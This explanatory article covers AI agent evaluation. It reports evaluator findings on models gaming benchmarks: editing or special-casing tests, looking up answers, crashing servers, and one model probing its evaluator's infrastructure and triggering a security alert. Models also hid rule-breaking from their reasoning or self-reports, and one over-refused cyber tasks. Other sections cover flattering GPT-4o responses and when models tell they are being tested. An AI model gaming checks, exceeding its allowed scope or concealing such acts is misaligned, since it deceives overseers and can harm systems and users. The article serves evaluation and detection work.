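In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, had searched old transcripts for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that invalidates the measurement. CAISI explains that this definition depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. A model that downloads a published fix may have broken no stated rule, but its score doesn't measure whether it can repair software.

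Hamin and Edelman divide the cases into solution contamination, in which the model gets hold of information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended work. A language model searched the transcripts, and people checked every successful case it found:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Kind of cheating | Share of transcripts |
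|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | found answers or walkthroughs online | solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | read newer versions of the code | solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | disabled checks or wrote code only for the test cases | grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | grader gaming | 4.8% |

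These rates are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases. The rate for CVE-Bench is much higher partly because a few of its 15 tasks had loopholes that several models found. Overall rates can therefore hide a serious problem in particular tasks.

The rates also count only successful cheating. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess the secret string in at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the evaluation harness restores them before grading.

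The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead counted attempts to cheat. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all the models it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks. In these tasks, a model has to find a string hidden in a simulated network and may attack only certain systems. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside that scope or broke an explicit rule. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

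AISI's higher rates don't contradict CAISI's, because AISI counts attempts to cheat and CAISI counts successes. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they know of no successful cheating in the results they have reported. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than less capable ones, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train their models.

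Failed attempts can still do harm. A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model working on it tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

CAISI and AISI both had to judge whether an action was cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids that problem by making every coding task a canary case, with tests that contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test passes only if the function returns false for 7. Any solution that passes the tests has violated the specification, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

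A language model altered the tests. In the "one-off" version of a task, it changed the expected result of one test. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the correct test and added another that contradicts it. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini confirmed that both the original fix and an empty patch failed the altered tests.

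The agents were told to stop and report any flawed test. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote special code for the tested input, created an object that counts as equal to anything, or made a function return a different answer the second time it was called.

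The design is cleaner than most, but some of its tasks are faulty too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that used the benchmark, dropped 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the altered test files were broken, some so badly that they no longer compiled. The benchmark could count a model as cheating if it repairs such a file and then passes, even though the repair is reasonable.

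Two later experiments tested newer models. Ghosh used the LiveCodeBench tasks in *Truthgate* (2026), and Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small Python tasks on the same principle for *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026).

| Model | Cheating rate, Ghosh | Cheating rate, Ozer and Nti |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7% | not tested |
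| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 86% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | not tested | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 65% |

Sonnet 5.5's cheating rate depended heavily on the setup. All 39 of its cheats in Ghosh's experiment were on one-off tasks, where it wrote a special case for the altered test. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, it never did this in 120 attempts. The tasks there were much easier, and the agent finished by submitting a report in which it could point out the contradiction. In Ghosh's setup, a submission that failed the tests came back with feedback, up to a limit of three. Either difference could matter, but neither experiment tested them separately.

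It's also debatable how much of this behaviour is cheating rather than a reasonable response to contradictory instructions. Ozer and Nti told their agents to follow the specification, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When they added that the specification takes priority, all seven models they tried stopped cheating, with no cases in 280 attempts. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Many models seem to have treated the tests as the real requirement until told otherwise.

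But confusion can't explain all the cheating. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks under the strict instructions. In Ozer and Nti's main experiment, the three models that cheated noted the contradiction while reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly told the user about it in only 27%. Without that warning, the user has a faulty program and no reason to check it.

### How the scoring rule decides the result

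Once an evaluator has found cheating, it has to decide how to score those trials. Suppose the refund agent with the Python tool read the answer key in some of its 100 trials, and the new version did so more often than the old one:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Honest passes | 66 | 62 |
| Passes by cheating | 4 | 18 |
| Failures | 30 | 20 |
| Score if cheating counts as failure | 66% | 62% |
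| Score without the cheated trials | 69% | 76% |
| Score if cheating counts as success | 70% | 80% |

The new version wins under two of the three rules, although it solved fewer tasks honestly.

METR ran into this problem on a much larger scale with GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR published three estimates:

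| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model would have failed without the loophole, which underestimates a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved. Counting them as successes credits the model with abilities it hasn't shown. Discarding them assumes that the remaining trials are representative, and in this case it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

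For a team tuning an agent, counting cheats as failures is the safest of the three, because it never rewards a version for cheating more. But it doesn't show whether the agent can do the task without cheating. To find that out, the team has to close the loophole and rerun those tasks with both versions.

### Reviewing transcripts

All three scoring rules depend on finding the cheating first, usually by having a language model flag suspicious transcripts for people to check. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a reviewer model that flags too much, such as every internet search, and narrowing its instructions after people have examined the results. CAISI's reviewer models became more reliable when given the task's intended solution and examples of what not to flag. Using several models also helped, because their disagreements exposed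 unclear rules.

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose a reviewer reads transcripts of 10,000 runs, 20 of which contain cheating, and catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 18 real cases and about 200 honest runs, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If the team automatically gave every flagged run a zero, most of those zeros would go to honest runs.

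A reviewer's misses are harder to count because nobody knows how many cheats there are. ImpossibleBench avoids this problem because every pass is a known cheat. As reviewers, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 86 to 89% of the cheats on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the code spans many files. Plausible excuses sometimes fooled them. In one case, the agent made the software prefer an outdated setting, as the altered test required, and the reviewer accepted its explanation that this preserved backward compatibility.

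Ghosh's newer judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 cheats in the experiment and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Those five all contained something unusual, such as an attempt to install software from the internet. Fixed rules that checked for signs such as edited test files and copied test values caught 27 of the 55 cheats. The tasks were short and the cheats were plain special cases, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the judge would do on a large codebase.

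Asking the agent about cheating is easy but unreliable. In Ghosh's experiment, all 55 cheating agents named their special case when asked for a final report, though Sonnet and Opus had never mentioned theirs before that. When AISI asked models about prohibited or suspicious actions, they didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. A model can describe what it changed without having to admit that it broke a rule, so a refund team might learn more by asking "What did you do, and why?" than "Did you cheat?"

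The model's written reasoning often doesn't reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports from AISI's data that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides for itself when to reason. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. AISI also found cases where a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

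Some evidence comes from outside transcript review. During another AISI cyber test in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team first noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Network logs are therefore worth keeping even when a reviewer reads every transcript.

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. In an earlier review of 6,390 cyber transcripts, AISI noticed that many runs by one model were unusually long. The model had refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts, mostly by repeatedly submitting its refusal as an answer, so its pass rate was a poor measure of whether it could solve those tasks. Simple searches were enough to find this problem. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes ready-made scanners, including a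 plain text search for missing commands and a language model that looks for refusals.

### Leaderboard rules, clearer instructions and closed loopholes

After the incidents on its leaderboard, Terminal-Bench changed its rules. Submitters must provide a transcript for every passing trial, and an agent judge checks each one for reward hacking. A hacked trial scores zero. If the submitter has altered the benchmark or given the agent task-specific information, the maintainers remove the whole submission and decide case by case whether the organisation may submit again. Submitters can challenge a verdict, and the maintainers plan to publish the judge so that developers can check their runs before submitting.

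Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders find cheating that the maintainers miss, as Stein and colleagues' search shows. But the submitter's own software produces these transcripts, and if it leaves out part of what the model received, a leaked answer may not appear. Publishing the judge lets developers correct honest mistakes before submitting, but it also lets anyone tune a harness until it passes the judge. The maintainers could check more reliably by inspecting the harness and running it themselves on some unpublished tasks.

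Clearer task rules prevent some cheating and make the rest easier to identify. CAISI found that it had never told models not to look up Cybench answers online. On CVE-Bench, its rules had forbidden any outside information, although human researchers would normally download the software's source code. The new rules allow downloading the source code but forbid looking up details of the vulnerability, and they count crashing the server without exploiting that vulnerability as a failure. The new rules also reduced false alarms in transcript review.

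Telling agents that their work will be checked has had mixed results. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 one-off tasks without a notice, on 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and on 6 when told that a person would review the work. Telling it not to write special cases for tests worked best, with only one cheat. Ozer and Nti also tested a notice about a human auditor, but found no effect that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Stating the rule seems more dependable than announcing a check, although the models AISI tested broke explicit rules too.

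Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a human can also reduce cheating. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, but the option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero for all models, but the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks.

The refund team should keep these instructions in a part of the prompt that an automatic optimiser can't edit during tuning. If some tasks in the suite have faulty tests, an instruction to put the specification first will lower the agent's score on those tasks, and an optimiser guided only by the score may delete it.

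Closing a loophole keeps the cheating out of the score, but models may still look for the loophole. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, after removing later versions of the code and blocking the internet. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 still searched for the finished fix, in the project's history or elsewhere on the machine. Opus 4.8's only flagged action was an ordinary look at installed packages. Some of Gui's categories include actions that can be part of normal debugging, such as listing system folders, so the exact counts are less convincing than the clear attempts to find a fix online.

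Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers, but the experiment didn't examine their training. The experiment also found more cheating attempts on harder tasks, whereas ImpossibleBench had found more cheating on tasks that were easier in their original form. The two results may be compatible, because Gui counted attempts and ImpossibleBench counted successes. A model may try to cheat when it gets stuck, but if it can't understand the code, it will also struggle to write a cheat that passes.

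When the refund team's agent tries to open the answer keys and is blocked, the attempt uses up part of the trial but doesn't affect the score. It also shows what the agent might try in production, where the same Python tool could reach customer records. The team should therefore log blocked attempts and compare their number between versions, as it does with pass rates.

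## Checking eval scores against real use

Suppose the refund team has repaired its tasks, kept a held-out set and found no cheating. The agent passes 92% of the held-out tasks, yet customers complain. Before deciding on a refund, the agent asks for an email address, a postcode, the order number, a photo and the delivery date, one message at a time. The simulated customers answer every question, but 300 of 1,000 real customers give up halfway. If the agent decides correctly for 92% of the other 700, it has handled 644 of the 1,000 customers correctly, or 64%.

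New tasks with the same patient customers wouldn't reveal the problem. The 92% is a sound measure of how often the agent decides correctly once it has all the facts, but the shop wants to know how well the agent handles refund requests.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim people want to base on it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) traces the idea to psychology, where researchers test traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. The paper distinguishes several aspects of construct validity, including content validity, which means that the tasks cover everything important about the thing being measured, and predictive validity, which means that the score forecasts later performance. The refund suite lacks content validity because its simulated customers never leave, and it therefore lacks predictive validity too.

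Bean and 28 other reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Simulated users are a common weak point. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* calls their tendency to be too cooperative "benevolence bias". In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 when only the model playing the customer changed. The simulated customers' most common fault was revealing information too early, but the agent passed almost as often when this happened as when it didn't, so the fault is hard to detect from the score.

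### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified uses tests to judge whether a patch is good, while in a real open-source project a maintainer makes that judgment. METR (2026) had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by agents built on five models, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this figure, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

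After this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The agents' average score was about 24 points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. Some rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Some broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the reported problem. Accepting any patch at least 80% of the way to being mergeable gave similar results.

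METR leaves open whether the agents could do better. They had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review, and better prompts might fix many of the style problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. Maintainer acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this trend was weak and depended on which models were included. The gap between acceptance and test scores appeared in all three projects. A team that tunes a coding agent on these tests alone has no reason to expect more readable code, because the tests don't measure readability.

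### Two releases that passed their checks

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. The offline evals, which run without real users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release evals measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results, completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

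OpenAI now plans to let such doubts from expert testers block a release even when the A/B results look good. That seems sensible when the evals don't measure the suspected fault. We can't tell from this case how often testers' doubts are justified, because companies don't publish post-mortems about doubts that turn out to be unfounded.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse for some users in March and April 2026. One change, meant to make the agent less wordy, told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions on the chosen evals. After the release, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6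 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

Another change lowered the agent's default reasoning effort. The evals had correctly shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but they couldn't measure which mattered more to users. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change after about five weeks. The third was a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Tests that start a fresh session and run it without a break would never trigger that bug.

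### Offline scores that favour the wrong version

A case from customer support is closer to the refund shop. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained several versions of a support agent at T-Tech. One version earned extra reward for answering in the way human operators do. An LLM judge, calibrated against human verdicts, preferred its answers to those of the final version in 74.2% of comparisons, leaving out ties. The researchers then assigned about 3,800 customers at random to each version for nine days:

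| Version | Answers with unsupported or rule-breaking content, offline | Met the customer's need, offline | Closed without a human, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on another model's answers | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| Rewarded for operator style | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Final version | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% |

The version with the preferred style did worst with customers. Ranking by the middle column would have put the eventual winner last, while ranking by the first column would have put all three versions in the right order. A random ranking of three versions is right one time in six, so this result doesn't establish that unsupported content is the best predictor. It does show that an offline score can measure style accurately and still mislead a team about how conversations turn out.

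Benchmarks can mislead in the same way. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, tested versions of the coding agent OpenHands with 15,000 users. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users rated the agent about 8% lower with GPT-5 and preferred Claude on four of the seven corresponding types of work.

The paper also reports a weak negative correlation between benchmark differences and rating differences, but this result is shaky. The text gives −0.11 and the table gives −0.18, while the correlation calculated from the table's seven pairs of differences is about +0.3. Some of the ratings also come from as few as 35 sessions per group, so the safest reading is that the benchmarks were of little use in predicting which model users would prefer.

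A poor suite can also hide an improvement. Qodo's short coding evals did not show Claude Opus 4.5's gains on longer tasks, and a company that trusted such a score might have kept its old model. The refund team could make this mistake if all its tasks end within five messages and a new model's main strength is remembering what a customer said twenty messages earlier.

### What each outside check can establish

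Anthropic's guide to evals recommends combining them with several other sources of evidence, each with its own blind spots:

| Check | What a team can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Production monitoring | how often something happens in live use, such as customers leaving | whether a decision was right, since live cases have no answer key |
| A/B test | whether a new version changes what happens to users | why it does so, and effects that take longer than the test |
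| User feedback | problems that nobody anticipated | the experience of people who don't respond |
| Expert review | whether a decision was right and where the agent went wrong | rare faults, because experts can read only a sample |

Monitoring would quickly reveal the 300 customers who gave up, but only after they had a bad experience, and the cause isn't always clear. Anthropic's three changes affected different Claude Code users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Outsiders can sometimes monitor an agent too. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls.

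An A/B test provides better evidence of cause because it assigns users to versions at random, but it needs many users. If 60% of refund customers get their problem solved, reliably detecting a 5-point gain takes about 1,500 customers per version, and a 2-point gain takes about 9,300. A shop with 300 refund conversations a week would need ten weeks to detect the 5-point gain and more than a year to detect the 2-point gain.

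Even a large A/B test can rank two versions in the wrong order, because users change what they ask for. Hannah Li's *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) gives an example with two email-writing models. Both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but on difficult requests the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages people to bring it harder requests.

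Each model starts with 100 routine requests, and 90 users continue to a second. With the old model, 80 of them make another routine request and 10 a difficult one. With the new model, the numbers are reversed. The second-round success rates are then

$$\frac{80(0.9)+10(0.3)}{90}=83.3\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{10(0.9)+80(0.7)}{90}=72.2\%.$$

The new model has the lower success rate even though it is at least as good at both kinds of request. An offline eval that gives both models the same requests would rank them correctly. In an A/B test, the team has to compare success rates for each kind of request separately and record how the mix changed. The refund agent might likewise get more complicated complaints once customers trust it.

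User feedback is scarce. In Chen's experiment, users rated only about 5% of sessions, and those who did had sent more messages than the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict ratings from features of a session, such as the user's tone and whether the agent had saved its work. They estimate the average rating as

$$\hat\mu = \bar{Y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right),$$

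where $\bar{Y}$ is the average real rating, the two $\bar{f}$ terms are average predictions for unrated and rated sessions, and $\lambda$ controls how much the predictions count. Suppose users gave an average of 4.0 stars, and the model predicts 3.8 for those sessions and 3.9 for the unrated ones. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is 4.1. A prediction model that is always too pessimistic does no harm, because its error cancels out in the subtraction. This narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40% on average, but it relies on rated and unrated sessions being alike.

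Asking an LLM judge what users would think is a poor substitute for asking users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked four judges to predict whether people would like parts of a personalised research report. None did better than always guessing the more common answer.

### How a use measure can go wrong

Each of these measures is still a proxy, and as with any eval, optimising for it can make it less reliable. The GPT-4o update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But people tend to like agreeable answers, so a model can improve its ratings by agreeing with users without helping them. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting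 sycophancy.

OpenAI also included thumbs ratings among the measures in its A/B tests. The test may therefore have favoured the same agreeable answers as the training, in which case its good result was weak confirmation. A forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A flattering answer can please someone during the test and lead to a bad decision after it ends.

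The refund agent could earn more thumbs-up ratings by approving claims that the policy forbids. It could also raise its average by passing hard cases to humans, without improving any conversation. If the agent satisfies 90% of customers in 70 easy cases and 40% in 30 hard ones, overall satisfaction is 75%. Passing on all the hard cases raises satisfaction with the agent to 90%. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe this trade-off at Nubank, a digital bank that tracks satisfaction together with the share of problems solved without a human.

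That second measure can also be misleading, because an agent can avoid handovers by making it hard to reach a person. So T-Tech tracked how many customers came back within 48 hours. In a later A/B test, the final version closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the old scripted bot. Fewer customers came back (28.9% versus 34.1%), so the extra closures probably weren't just customers giving up.

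The exact definition of a measure also matters. In an A/B test in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a new assistant offered to connect users to a person in 2.5% of its responses, down from 9.6%. Actual handovers hardly changed, at 8.2% compared with 8.6%. A team that counted only offers would have wrongly reported a large saving in staff time.

### Tracking the suite against use

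The refund team can check its suite at each release with a simple routine:

1. Choose one measure of real use that nobody tunes the agent on, such as the share of customers whose problem is solved without a second contact within a week.
2. Record this measure and the suite score for every release.
3. Look at whether the two move together, both over all releases and over the latest few.
4. If the score rises while the use measure falls for two releases in a row, stop tuning and find out why.
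5. Revise the suite, then rerun stored versions of the agent on it.

Its first eight releases might look like this:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite score | 62% | 66% | 70% | 74% | 78% | 82% | 86% | 88% |
| Solved without a second contact | 51% | 54% | 58% | 60% | 61% | 60% | 58% | 57% |

The correlation is 0.99 over the first four releases and −0.99 over the last four. Over all eight it is 0.62, which looks good, so a team that watched only that figure would notice the reversal much too late. The rule in step 4 would have the team stop at release 7.

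Eight releases are too few to prove much, because a correlation between eight pairs of numbers has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The second row could also fall for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a change in customers or a courier strike. Keeping a small random group of customers on the previous version helps to separate these outside changes from the effects of the new version, since a strike would affect both groups.

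To find out why the measures diverged, the team can read live conversations where the customer came back afterward even though its graders would have passed the conversation. If many of these customers had lost patience with the agent's questions, the team should add simulated customers who leave when asked too many. The revised suite should then score releases 7 and 8 below release 5. Matching the live results of past releases is only a minimum requirement, because the team knew those results when it revised the suite, so the next release will be a fairer test.

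The team can also track each grader separately. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that proposes strategies for companies to try in A/B tests, and compares an LLM judge's scores for the proposals with the live results. The overall score correlated with the outcome at 0.67, and the correctness score alone at 0.74. If the refund team finds that its judge's empathy score is unrelated to repeat contacts, it can give that score less weight.

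Offline evals can be a useful guide to live results. Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two at Nubank. The bank's card-delivery agent scored 37 points higher than earlier versions on a survey measure based on whether customers would recommend the service, and the share of problems solved without a human was 29 points higher. The researchers work for the bank and are describing their own method, but they measured these gains in A/B tests with real customers.

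But Nubank releases only versions that pass the offline evals, so a correlation across released versions leaves out those the suite rejected. Some of those might have been better, as Opus 4.5 was for Qodo. The refund team can occasionally run an A/B test on a version that scored no higher than the current one, as long as it passes the essential checks on identity and refund amounts. If customers do better with it, the suite is missing something or is saturated.

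### When the model recognises a test

A score can also mislead if the model can tell it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently in real use. The refund suite contains many clues, such as customers who never make typing errors and a database with only a handful of orders. A model that recognised them might follow the identity rule more carefully than it would with real customers.

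Ghosh's experiment with contradictory coding tests gives an idea of how large such an effect could be. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated only a little over a third as often when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript. But because the model was told about the check, the experiment doesn't show how often it would recognise a test unaided.

A difference between test and live behaviour doesn't prove that the model recognised the test. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, 2025) found that the same model can answer the same question differently in a logged-in user's session than in a test without user history. The refund team can reduce the effects of both test recognition and missing history by building test tasks from real conversations, with personal details replaced and the usual customer history included. It can then compare how often the agent skips the identity check in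 those tasks and in live logs. If the live rate is clearly higher, the team should rely on the logs for that rule, whatever the cause.
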